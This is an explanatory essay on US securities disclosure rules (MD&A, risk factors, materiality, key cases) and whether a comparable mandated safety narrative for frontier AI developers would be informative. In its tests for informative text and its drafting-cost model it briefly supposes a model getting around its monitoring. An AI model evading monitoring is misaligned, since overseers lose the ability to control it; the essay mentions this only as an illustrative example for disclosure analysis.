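# Would a Required Management Risk Narrative for Frontier AI Developers Be Informative or Boilerplate?

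## What do US securities rules make managers say about risk?

A management risk narrative would be a legally required report in which managers at the companies that train the most capable AI models regularly describe, in their own words, the safety trends and uncertainties they already know about. The idea borrows from US securities law, which has for decades required managers of public companies to give a similar account of financial trends and uncertainties in a section of their filings called Management's Discussion and Analysis, or MD&A. The same filings carry a separate list of "risk factors", and critics have long dismissed much of that list as boilerplate, meaning text so general or so widely copied that it would fit almost any company in the industry. A safety narrative could turn out like either the MD&A or the risk factors.

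### The SEC and its documents

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that oversees US securities markets. Congress created it in 1934, after the crash of 1929. The laws it enforces rely mainly on disclosure. They require the seller of a share to publish what a buyer would want to know, but the SEC does not judge whether the share is a good investment. A company comes under the reporting rules when it sells shares to the general public, lists them on a US exchange, or passes certain limits on assets and number of shareholders. A private company that raises its money from venture funds and other large investors mostly stays outside these rules, however large it grows, though the laws against fraud still apply.

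Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a prospectus as part of a registration statement on Form S-1. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one on 26 October 2026. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, the company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and warned that autonomous AI systems could bring legal obligations, security failures and liabilities that insurance may not cover. The number of shares and the price range were still blank, which is normal at that stage.

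A public company files an annual report with audited accounts (the 10-K) and a shorter report after each of the first three quarters (the 10-Q). It also files an 8-K, usually within four business days, after any event on a fixed list, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of the chief executive. The MD&A belongs in the 10-K, the 10-Q and the S-1, and according to Securities Law Blog's *An Overview of MD&A* (2014) it takes more input and effort from officers and directors than any other part. An 8-K contains no MD&A or list of risk factors, and managers need not explain in it what they expect to happen next.

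Regulation S-K governs what goes into these documents, apart from the financial statements. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Paul Atkins complained in January 2026 that the regulation had grown enormously since 1982, and he has ordered a review of all of it.

### What counts as material

Most of these duties apply only to "material" information, a term the Supreme Court defined in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976). TSC's managers had asked shareholders to approve the sale of the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned about a third of TSC. Northway, one of the shareholders, sued, arguing that the document sent to them left out facts about National's influence over TSC and about the terms of the deal.

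Under the Supreme Court's test, an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The appeals court had included any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important, which Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, thought was too loose. In 1988 the Court applied the Supreme Court's test to people buying and selling shares.

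Marshall worried that under a lower standard, managers would bury shareholders in trivia for fear of being sued. Atkins cites the same passage and thinks this has happened anyway.

The definition of materiality sets no dollar figure, so the company makes the initial judgement about what is material. That judgement depends on what matters to investors. Even a grave danger to the public may not be material if it is unlikely to cost the company anything, while a modest safety failure that threatens a large contract may well be. For ordinary businesses, what matters to investors and what matters to the public overlap a good deal, because people who suffer harm sue and customers leave. The extent of the overlap is much less clear for AI developers, especially where the harm would be very large, very unlikely, or hard to trace to one company's model.

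### Two accounts of risk in one filing

The MD&A is supposed to let investors see the company as its managers see it. Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300 — Financial Information* reproduces, requires managers to focus on material events and uncertainties they know of that are "reasonably likely" to make past results a poor guide to future ones. "Reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote", and managers apply it in two steps that depend on what they know and how likely they think it is.

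The law firm Nixon Peabody summarises the requirements. Managers must explain the reasons for material changes in the accounts, in words and in numbers, even where two changes within a line item cancel out. They must say what cash the company will need and where it will come from. For accounting estimates that involve substantial guesswork, they must explain why the estimate is uncertain, how much it has changed over the period, and how sensitive the reported figures are to the assumptions behind it. This last requirement is fairly demanding by the standards of corporate prose, because a company cannot meet it just by saying that its estimates are uncertain.

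Item 105, reproduced in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". The company must put each risk under a heading that describes it and explain concisely how it affects the company or its shares. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. A company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the discussion runs to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

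Different people tend to write the two sections. Finance staff usually draft the MD&A, and the executives who run the business revise it, because only they can explain why margins fell. Lawyers do most of the work on the risk factors. The law firm Cooley publishes an interactive drafting guide for the S-1, and Cooley's *Risk Factors* describes the aim as giving potential investors a comprehensive understanding of the risks. That aim encourages long lists. Item 105 doesn't require a company to rank its risks or put a probability on any of them, and a lawyer has little to lose by adding another risk.

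The difference matters most when a risk has already begun to happen. Franzen noted that Anthropic's prospectus includes a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents. As a risk factor, that sentence could stand unchanged for years. But suppose reviewers at several large customers had fallen behind, and those customers had started to cancel contracts. If the lost revenue were material, managers would have to explain it in the MD&A, and if they thought more cancellations reasonably likely, they would have to say that too. The word "may" in the risk factor would also become a legal problem. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a warning can mislead investors if it presents a risk as hypothetical after it has come to pass. Companies therefore have a legal reason to update a stale warning, but it is mainly the threat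 of a later lawsuit, whereas Item 303 requires them to describe the present state of affairs from the start.

The MD&A is also limited, because it covers only matters that bear on the company's financial condition and results. If managers knew that their models were getting harder to monitor, but did not expect this to affect revenue, costs or cash, Item 303 would not require them to mention it.

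### How the rules developed

The SEC's first guidance on the subject, in 1968 and 1974, asked companies to explain their summary of earnings. The 1974 version used percentage thresholds to mark which changes needed a comment. In 1980 the agency replaced this with roughly the present form of Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), which covered the financial statements as a whole and left managers to decide what was worth discussing.

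The SEC later issued two long pieces of guidance. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (1989) reported on a review of companies' filings and explained how to decide whether a known trend needs disclosure. After the Enron scandal, the SEC (2003) asked for more analysis and less repetition of figures already in the accounts.

Risk factors first appeared in prospectuses, which buyers use to decide whether to take a chance on an unfamiliar company. The SEC did not add them to the annual report until 2005, as Item 1A of the 10-K, from which smaller companies are exempt. The 2005 rule originally required companies to describe their "most significant" risks and barred them from including risks that could apply to any company.

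The SEC amended both duties in 2020. For risk factors, it changed "most significant" to "material" and softened the ban on generic risks, which are now discouraged but have a place reserved for them. The agency wanted text "more tailored to the particular facts and circumstances of each registrant", as quoted in the National Law Review, and perhaps shorter text too. One study cited in the SEC's release found that the word count of risk factor sections grew by more than half between 2006 and 2014, while that of the rest of the 10-K grew by about a tenth.

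The MD&A amendments, which took effect in February 2021, moved further toward principles-based disclosure. They added a statement of the section's objective, abolished the five-year table of selected financial data and the table of contractual obligations, and made "reasonably likely" the threshold in a clause on costs and revenues that had previously covered only events that *will* cause a change. Some of those who objected to losing the five-year table said they had not seen companies provide trend disclosure in the MD&A "to any significant extent", although the rule already called for it (SEC 2021). The agency answered that the requirement remained in force and that it did not expect companies to disclose less, but this did not address the complaint about what companies did in practice. The SEC itself noted, as Nixon Peabody reports, that many companies simply recite the size of each change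 from one year to the next, so managers can evidently write boilerplate in an MD&A too.

### Which AI developers file with the SEC

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define these models by the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, for example, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SEC rules depend instead on who owns a company's shares and how the company sold them. The best-known US developers had the following status under SEC rules in early December 2026.

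| Developer | Models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Part of Alphabet, a long-listed company |
| Meta | Llama and later models | Long listed |
| xAI | Grok | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT | Private; has filed confidentially to list |

Microsoft and Amazon are listed and train large models, but in October 2026 Anthropic became the first US company whose main business is training frontier models to publish a prospectus. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls it the first major AI lab to become a publicly traded company, and reports that it offered 980 million shares at $83 each and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed five months earlier, but most of its investors were presumably also buying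 into its rocket and satellite businesses. Anthropic's first annual report (10-K) is due in 2027, so its managers have yet to describe a full year as a public company.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). SEC staff review and comment on a confidential filing, but the public cannot read it until shortly before the company starts marketing its shares. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has since ruled out a listing in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment, and that the company needs to be free to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. OpenAI's managers therefore do not have to give the public an MD&A during a period that Altman himself singles out for its safety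 problems.

Even a publicly listed developer may not have to disclose a particular risk, because materiality depends on the size of the whole company. Alphabet would have to disclose a failed safety test on a Gemini model only if the failure were large relative to its search, advertising and cloud businesses. Anthropic sells little besides access to Claude, so a comparable failure there would be much more likely to count as material.

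### Telling informative text from boilerplate

A text about risk is informative if it can change a knowledgeable reader's estimate of that risk. Someone who follows AI closely already knows that models can behave unexpectedly and that laws may change, and gains nothing from reading it again in a filing. Four tests make the idea easier to check against real documents:

- The text is specific to the company. It contains facts that would become false if a competitor's name replaced the company's own. "Our models may produce harmful outputs" fails. A statement that a particular model got around its monitoring in a given month, and that the repair delayed its release by three weeks, would pass.
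- It changes when the facts change. A paragraph that survives a serious incident word for word fails. New wording with the same content fails as well, which is why a simple count of edited words can mislead.
- It differs between companies. Where two developers face different dangers, or handle the same danger differently, a reader should be able to tell this from what they write. Some similarity is fair, since they train similar systems and share many of the same problems.
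- It predicts something. Readers who have the text should do better than readers who lack it at forecasting later events, such as incidents, delayed releases, lawsuits or losses.

A text can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. For example, a company could mention its own products in every sentence without revealing how dangerous they are. Prediction comes closest to what "informative" means, but it is the hardest to check for the frontier AI risks that worry people most. Catastrophes are rare, and a warning about one may be well founded even if it never happens. Any check therefore has to rely on smaller incidents, and it is uncertain how well they substitute for catastrophes.

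## How does the duty to disclose known trends and uncertainties work?

Until 1973 the SEC did not allow companies to put forecasts in their filings. Romajas (1993), in *The Duty to Disclose Forward-Looking Information*, traces the ban to a fear that unsophisticated investors would trust a forecast too much because it appeared in an official document. The SEC then allowed voluntary forecasts, and in 1980 it began requiring one kind of statement about the future: managers must explain in the MD&A what is likely to follow from things they already know. If a major customer has stopped buying and probably won't come back, the company has to discuss it. The SEC took Ronson to court in 1983 for leaving out such a discussion. Forecasting sales three years from now is still optional. A safe harbor protects speakers from liability for both kinds of statement under stated conditions.

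### What Item 303 requires

Item 303(a), which sets the objective of the MD&A, requires managers to provide the material information a reader needs to assess the company's finances. This includes the size and certainty of its cash flows and any statistics managers think would help. They must also describe and quantify matters that have had a material impact on results or that, based on "management's assessment", are reasonably likely to have one in the future.

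When the SEC proposed this wording, one commenter worried that a duty to write from management's perspective could force companies to reveal confidential information, such as their target markets. The SEC adjusted the sentence. The required disclosures should let a reader see the company roughly as its managers do, but managers don't have to publish everything they know.

The trends clause, Item 303(b)(2)(ii), requires a company to disclose "known trends or uncertainties" that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material impact on sales, revenue or income from continuing operations (profit from the businesses the company still runs). The impact can be favorable or unfavorable, so a company must explain both a likely loss and a windfall that may not last. If managers know of events, such as increases in wages or the prices of materials, that are reasonably likely to change the relationship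 between costs and revenue, they must also disclose that change where it is material. For an AI developer, this could include a known rise in the price of computing power. Item 303 has similar requirements for trends that affect a company's cash and its sources of finance.

The duty does not name an industry or a type of risk. In 2020, some commenters asked the SEC to be more prescriptive and give examples of what to discuss. The SEC refused, reasoning that a general rule can cover new subjects without constant amendment. The old Item 303 offers some support for this, because it separately required companies to discuss inflation. One commenter said that many companies responded with boilerplate, and that few if any of these passages were useful to investors. The SEC abolished the requirement, and companies now have to discuss inflation only where it is part of a known trend or helps explain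 a material change in results. One commenter's impression is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because a company that has to write about a topic every year will write something even when it has nothing to report.

### The two-step test

In its 1989 release, the SEC told managers how to decide whether to disclose something they know about:

1. Is it likely to happen? If managers determine that it is not reasonably likely to, they can leave it out.
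2. If they cannot determine that, they must assume that it will happen and look objectively at the consequences. They then have to disclose it, unless they determine that a material effect on the company is not reasonably likely.

Suppose a developer's largest customer is reviewing its contract after a safety incident, and managers don't know whether it will cancel. Because they cannot rule out a cancellation, they have to assume it will happen and work out the lost revenue. They will almost certainly have to disclose the review if the contract brings in a tenth of the company's revenue, but probably not if it brings in a thousandth.

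The double negatives make disclosure the default. A manager who cannot tell what will happen must still consider the consequences, and cannot use the uncertainty as a reason to stay silent.

It is less clear how improbable an event must be before managers can leave it out. Romajas reports two attempts to put numbers on the test. Edward Fleischman, a former SEC commissioner, suggested that "reasonably likely" might mean a probability of around 40%. Another commentator read the test as treating the probability as 100% unless managers can show that it is close to zero. Managers could leave out an event with a 20% probability under the first reading, but would have to treat it as certain under the second. The SEC has since declined to set a percentage.

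By 2020, some commenters had told the SEC that companies did not understand the test well and that it forced them to prove a negative. The SEC kept the "reasonably likely" threshold and restated the test. Managers should now disclose a known uncertainty if it meets three conditions. The event must be more than remotely likely, or managers must be unable to assess its likelihood. It must be reasonably likely to have a material effect if it happens. Leaving it out must matter to a reasonable investor, by the standard of TSC v. Northway. The SEC added that companies need not affirm that a material event will not happen.

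The SEC called these changes clarifications and kept the rule for unknown probabilities, but the default toward disclosure looks weaker. In 1989 managers had to disclose unless they could rule out a material effect. Under the restated test, they must disclose if they find such an effect reasonably likely and investors would care about it. A manager who is unsure of both the size and the probability of the effect now seems to have more room to say nothing.

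Managers make these judgements themselves, but sincerely believing them is not enough. *Current Accounting Issues and Related Developments Affecting the Division of Corporation Finance* (Bayless, 1992) summarises the 1989 release as requiring each determination to be "objectively reasonable, viewed as of the time the determination is made". This means a sensible person with the same information could have reached the same conclusion on that date. A company does not break the rule merely because something it reasonably thought remote later happened.

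The test also starts from what managers know, and Item 303 does not require a company to look for trends. An AI developer that had never tested its models for some danger might therefore have nothing to disclose about it, while a more careful competitor would have more to report. This is a modest problem for ordinary businesses, which need to track sales and costs anyway. It seems much more serious for safety problems that appear only when someone runs the right test.

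### Why the SEC rejected probability times magnitude

In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court extended the TSC standard to people buying and selling shares. The case concerned merger talks, and the Court held that whether talks that might fail are material depends on balancing the probability of the merger against its magnitude for the company. Lawyers often call this "probability times magnitude", although the Court gave no formula and expressly declined to decide how to treat other kinds of speculative information, such as earnings forecasts.

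In 1989 the SEC called the Basic test "inapposite" to Item 303. In 2020 one commenter asked the SEC to adopt it, arguing that the test was simple and that companies already applied it in other contexts. The SEC refused because it thought the test could lead companies to disclose matters that are large but improbable. It also noted that the Court had developed the test for a potential merger, where managers can readily estimate the probability, timing and effects. Other commenters had said the test was hard to apply where none of these is known.

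Romajas describes Item 303 as having a lower threshold than Basic, meaning that it requires more disclosure, whereas the SEC worried in 2020 that Basic would require too much. Both can be right, because which test requires more disclosure depends on the kind of event. The table shows three events at a hypothetical AI developer whose investors would care about any expected loss above $60 million. Real materiality judgements are not this mechanical, but the arithmetic shows where the tests give different results.

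| Event | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Item 303 | Probability times magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cancel after a known safety failure | 45% | $100 million | $45 million | Disclose | Leave out |
| A model causes a disaster | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | Leave out as remote | Disclose |
| A regulator suspends a product | Managers cannot say | $100 million | Unknown | Disclose | No clear answer |

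Item 303 covers the cancellations because managers who cannot rule them out must count the full $100 million, but it does not cover the disaster because managers never include that loss in the calculation.

A safety narrative that copied the "reasonably likely" threshold unchanged would leave out much of what it was meant to cover. The threshold is a reasonable way to keep a financial filing short, because investors can spread their money across many companies and would learn little from a list of every improbable catastrophe. But people outside the company cannot diversify away a disaster that affects them, and low-probability, very large harms are a big part of why anyone wants frontier developers to report on safety.

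Managers can call a disaster remote only if that judgement is objectively reasonable, and for many AI risks nobody has a well-supported probability. Read literally, the test would then require managers to assume the disaster will happen and disclose it. I doubt that many securities lawyers would accept this reading, because the uncertainty has to arise from something managers know, and the SEC said in 2020 that its approach should not produce "unnecessarily speculative information". Still, the text doesn't make clear what a developer must disclose if it has some evidence of a dangerous capability but no idea how likely that capability is to lead to harm.

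According to Romajas, the SEC does not require a company to discuss preliminary merger negotiations in its MD&A if the company believes that doing so would jeopardise the deal. Safety findings could need a similar exception, since a detailed account of an unfixed weakness might help an attacker.

### Caterpillar's profits in Brazil

The SEC's 1992 order against Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery, shows how the test applies. In 1989 Caterpillar's Brazilian subsidiary brought in about 5% of the company's revenue but 23% of its net profit. Casebriefs' *In The Matter Of Caterpillar, Inc* reports a total profit of $497 million, which makes Brazil's share about $114 million. The subsidiary's profit was unusually high because of currency gains, export subsidies, interest income and tax losses carried forward from earlier years. Many of these gains came from Brazil's hyperinflation,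 because the exchange rate lagged behind prices. Caterpillar combined the subsidiary's results with those of the rest of the company in its accounts, so investors could not see how much of the profit depended on Brazil.

Romajas gives the fullest account of what the company's managers knew and when. In January 1990 they recognised that the subsidiary might not repeat its performance, because they expected the incoming government to make sweeping economic reforms. In February they told the board that Brazil was "volatile" and that its impact was "so significant to reduced 1990 projected results" that they needed to explain it in some detail. At the same meeting, the directors approved an annual report whose only warning on the subject was that the new government would probably try to bring inflation down and that its policies could hurt Brazilian sales.

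Brazil's new government took office in March and began its reforms immediately. In April managers told Caterpillar's board that "profits in Brazil will be substantially lower than in 1989". In its next quarterly report, the company told investors that demand had increased despite the uncertain Brazilian economy, and that it "hasn't changed its outlook" since the annual report. After seeing the results for April and May, the company concluded that its Brazilian subsidiary would suffer significant losses in 1990, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Caterpillar Inc*.

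The test clearly required managers to disclose, in the February report, the risk that earnings in Brazil would fall, and to disclose it again in the quarterly report with the worse news from March and April. They knew about the uncertainty, and since they were already projecting lower results, they could not reasonably have decided that a drop was unlikely. They then had to assume that the earnings would fall, and losing a large part of 23% of net profit would be material by almost any standard.

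What Caterpillar did write was true, and it even mentioned the right country and the right cause. But it warned about sales, when the danger was to profit, and it gave readers no way to tell that Brazil mattered much to the company. An adequate paragraph, using only what managers knew in February 1990, might have looked like this:

> Our Brazilian subsidiary earned about 23% of our net profit in 1989, or roughly $114 million, on about 5% of our revenue. The subsidiary benefited from currency gains, export subsidies, interest income and tax losses carried forward, and many of these depended on very high inflation. The government that takes office in March is likely to act against inflation. We expect lower profit in Brazil in 1990 but cannot yet say how much lower. If the subsidiary only broke even and nothing else changed, our net profit would fall by almost a quarter.

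This passage is only about ninety words and does not need a forecast of Brazilian politics. Most of its value is in the first sentence, which gives only past figures. The SEC said Caterpillar should have discussed the risk of materially lower earnings and quantified it as far as was reasonably practicable. Reporting the subsidiary's results separately would not have been enough, because readers still would not have known whether managers thought those results could last.

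Caterpillar consented to an order to stop violating the reporting rules and to adopt procedures for complying with the MD&A requirements, but the SEC imposed no fine (SEC, 1992). The case was unusually easy to prove because the company had briefed its directors in detail shortly before publishing its vague disclosure. An investigator would have much more trouble showing what managers knew if they discussed a problem only informally or never brought it to the board.

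### Who can enforce the duty

SEC staff routinely review filings and send companies comment letters asking for explanations or changes. In the project that led to the 1989 release, staff examined the MD&As of 218 companies in 12 industries and asked 206 of the companies (94%) to amend or supplement their disclosures. These requests do not prove that the companies broke the law, but they suggest that most were not giving the SEC what it wanted. Romajas saw little improvement in later rounds. Bayless reports that in the fiscal year ending in September 1991, staff reviewed only about 24% of the companies that filed reports.

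If letters fail, the SEC can bring a case. In 1990, Congress gave it the power to issue cease-and-desist orders, which it used against Caterpillar. The Caterpillar case came twelve years after the duty took roughly its present form, and was the first SEC action to rest entirely on an inadequate MD&A. Earlier MD&A cases had also involved other violations.

Private investors have a stronger position when they buy shares in a public offering. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, omits "a material fact required to be stated therein". The S-1 must include an MD&A, so omitting a known trend that Item 303 covers can make the company liable, and investors do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them. People who bought shares in Anthropic's November 2026 offering have this protection for its prospectus.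 Section 11 can apply to an annual report only if the company later sells more shares under a registration statement that incorporates the report.

Investors who sue over annual and quarterly reports usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. Part (b) forbids both false statements and omissions that make "statements made" misleading. Courts disagreed for years about whether a breach of Item 303 could by itself support a private suit under this part. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that it cannot.

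Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored liquids in bulk, including a heavy fuel oil containing around 3% sulfur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for heavy fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the likely effect of the cap.

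Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion for the Court rested on the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth. A pure omission occurs when a company says nothing about a subject, in circumstances that give its silence no special meaning. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, because a court must identify a statement before it can decide whether an omission made it misleading. The Court contrasted the rule with Section 11, in which Congress did create liability for failing to speak.

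The US government supported Moab, arguing that reasonable investors know companies must report what Item 303 covers, so they will take silence to mean there is nothing to report. This is a fair description of how a disclosure system ought to work, but the Court thought accepting the argument would mean ignoring the words "statements made" in the rule and turning a ban on fraud into a general disclosure duty. Moab also warned of "broad immunity" for companies that fraudulently withhold required information. The Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths and the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself. Section 11 also still applies to pure omissions, as Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* points out.

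Under the decision, though, a company that writes nothing about a trend in its annual report is safer from private suits than one that writes something incomplete. Under today's law, investors might have had a half-truth claim over Caterpillar's sentence about its unchanged outlook, if they could also show intent or recklessness. They would have had no claim under Rule 10b-5(b) for silence alone if the company had never mentioned Brazil.

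## Why do companies write boilerplate about risk?

Companies write a great deal about risk, even though Macquarie might lead one to expect them to write as little as they can. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, was a commissioner in 2005 and supported adding risk factors to the annual report. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that the agency had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now on average one of the longest in a 10-K, and Atkins calls it "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". The lawyers have fairly good reasons for writing it this way, most of which concern what happens when someone sues.

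### Protection for forecasts

In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, partly because it thought lawsuits were scaring managers out of publishing forecasts. The act created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as a revenue projection or a plan to release a product. If a projection turns out wrong and investors sue, the company has two main defenses. It can show that it published "meaningful cautionary statements" alongside the projection, identifying important factors that could make results differ. Even without such statements, it wins if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the projection was false.

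Defendants much prefer to rely on the cautionary statements, because a judge can usually dismiss the case early by comparing the forecast with the warnings. Several appeals courts have held that managers' beliefs don't matter if the warnings are good enough. The other defence depends on what managers knew, so defendants may have to hand over years of emails. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, examined how judges ruled in such cases between 1996 and 2015. When a judge rejected the warnings, the odds of dismissal were about a seventh of what they were when the judge accepted them.

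Since 2005, companies have kept most of these warnings in the risk factors section of the 10-K. The section is supposed to inform investors, but it also helps protect the company from lawsuits when optimistic statements it published elsewhere turn out to be wrong.

Congress did not define "meaningful", but its negotiators wrote in the report accompanying the act that boilerplate would not qualify and that companies should describe specific, important risks. They also wrote that a company would not lose protection merely for failing to name the particular factor that made its forecast wrong. A lawyer who took both statements at face value would write a short list of specific warnings.

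The safe harbor covers only private suits, so the SEC can still sue. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. For those, companies rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed before 1995. Under this doctrine, a forecast is not materially misleading if the text around it adequately warned investors of what could go wrong.

A well-known example is a 1993 appeals court decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. Investors had bought $675 million of bonds to finance the casino. The prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but the casino soon went bankrupt. The investors sued and lost, because the prospectus had also warned them of risks specific to this casino, including its lack of operating history and intense competition. The judges added that a vague, blanket disclaimer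 would not have been enough.

Any forecasts in the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 offering therefore depend on the judge-made doctrine for protection, while the 1995 safe harbor can cover those in its first annual report. In both documents, the company gains from warning about anything that could plausibly go wrong and risks little if a warning proves unnecessary.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

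These protections apply to forecasts, but a warning can also mislead investors about the present. The federal appeals court for the western states held this in its 2021 Alphabet decision and went further in a case against Facebook.

In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business and reputation. The company had known since December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on many users from the developer of a personality quiz. Facebook's shares fell sharply in March 2018, when newspapers revealed the scale of the misuse, and investors sued. Facebook replied that it had warned about future harm to its business, and that none had occurred when it filed the report.

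The appeals court sided with the investors on this point in 2023. It held that Facebook could mislead them by presenting the misuse of data as purely hypothetical after it had happened, even if nobody yet knew how much damage would follow. The Supreme Court heard argument in Facebook's appeal in November 2024, then dismissed the appeal about two weeks later without deciding the question. The ruling therefore stands in the western states, including California, where most US frontier developers have their headquarters. Another appeals court had taken nearly the opposite view in 2015, in a case about the owner of KFC. It thought that readers understand risk factors as warnings about the future and do not expect them to report present problems.

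Facebook had also paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over similar warnings, without admitting or denying them.

A company can remove most of this legal risk by changing a few words, though. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Updating U.S. Form 10-Q Risk Factors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* advised companies to consider whether hypothetical risks had "become real". When one has, companies commonly replace "we may experience" with "we have experienced, and may in the future experience". This is more honest than the original. But people attack or misuse popular AI models all the time, so a developer could print that sentence in every filing without telling readers how often its safeguards failed or how bad the failures were.

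### A model of the drafter's choice

A calculation with invented figures shows when a company would choose to describe a risk specifically. Suppose a lawyer at an AI developer is deciding what to write about the risk that the company's monitoring of its models will fail. Management knows of a weakness in the monitoring that has not yet caused any trouble. The lawyer can write nothing, add a generic warning that "our safeguards may not be effective", or describe the weakness. An investor lawsuit that survives a motion to dismiss would cost the company $50 million.

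| What the company writes | Cost of publishing | Chance of a costly suit | Expected cost of suits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 6% | $3 million | $3 million |
| A generic warning | $10,000 | 2% | $1 million | $1.01 million |
| A specific warning | $1.7 million | 1.5% | $750,000 | $2.45 million |

Saying nothing is expensive here because it leaves the company's forecasts without a relevant warning. Publishing the specific warning is also expensive because competitors use it to win over customers worth $1.5 million, and the company pays engineers and lawyers another $200,000 to check and update it.

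The company should prefer the specific warning to the generic one only if it saves more in expected suits than it adds in publishing costs:

(p<sub>generic</sub> − p<sub>specific</sub>) × L > c<sub>specific</sub> − c<sub>generic</sub>

Here p is the chance of a costly suit, L is its cost, and c is the cost of publishing. In the table, the specific warning saves the company $250,000 but adds $1.69 million in costs, so the company writes the generic warning.

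It seems safe to assume that generic text costs almost nothing to add. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), Atkins said that public companies spend $2.7 billion a year filing their annual reports. There are roughly 4,000 listed companies, so the average is below $700,000 per report, and one more paragraph adds very little.

If the monitoring has already failed, the generic warning could mislead investors the way Facebook's did. If it raises the chance of a costly suit to 8%, its total cost becomes $4.01 million, and the company is better off being specific. Being specific becomes cheaper once that chance exceeds about 4.9%. But the company can also say nothing, which costs the least if Macquarie has cut the chance of a suit over silence to below 4.9%.

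The company may also choose to be specific if journalists have already reported the weakness. Publishing it then gives nothing away to competitors, so the specific warning costs only $950,000 in total, slightly less than the generic one. But readers also have the least to learn from it then. Being specific would have to bring in at least $1.44 million, perhaps through cheaper financing or more trust from customers, for the company to disclose a weakness that outsiders don't know about.

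Suppose a hospital that uses a company's AI model would gain $20 million from knowing about a weakness in it. That gain doesn't affect the company's decision about whether to disclose the weakness unless the hospital can pay for the information or sue the company for withholding it.

### How judges and SEC staff treat vague text

The model assumes that a specific warning slightly lowers the chance of a costly suit. The study by Cazier and colleagues suggests that even this small reduction may be an overestimate. The study's figures here come from the 2018 working paper; *The Accounting Review* published a version in 2021.

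In a study of 409 rulings from lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2015, judges accepted companies' risk warnings in 264 and rejected them in 145. Judges gave specific text as a reason for acceptance 57 times and objected to vague text 35 times. But the most common reason for rejection was that the company had left out a material risk (51 times), which a lawyer can guard against by adding more warnings. In 30 cases judges cited the length or number of the warnings in the company's favour. One judge described Motorola's risk factors as "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". In 13 cases judges pointed to similar wording that other courts had approved, and one judge accepted a company's text as "virtually identical" to such wording. In another 47 cases judges accepted the warnings without a clear explanation.

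The researchers then tested for a pattern in 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015. They used software to count the words in each company's risk factors and the share that referred to particular people, organisations, places, dates, times, sums of money or percentages. They compared each company with its closest competitor, and allowed for size, industry, share price volatility and other differences. A company at the 75th percentile for vagueness was 13.7 percentage points less likely to have its warnings rejected than one at the 25th. A company at the 75th percentile for length was 7.6 points less likely to have them rejected than one at the 25th.

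This is suggestive, but 144 lawsuits are not many for a statistical model with so many controls. The result for length is only weakly significant once the model includes the topics that companies wrote about. The sample contains only companies that investors had already sued, so the study cannot detect whether specific warnings persuade investors not to sue. The study also notes that vague risk sections may be better in some other way that it did not measure.

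Still, their explanation makes sense. A warning about "failures of our systems" covers every failure, including those that a warning about one kind of monitoring failure would leave out. If we raise the chance of a costly suit after a specific warning from 1.5% to 2.5% in the model, the company chooses the generic warning even when the facts are already public, because it costs $1.01 million and the specific one costs $1.45 million. Once the monitoring has failed, the company still prefers the specific warning.

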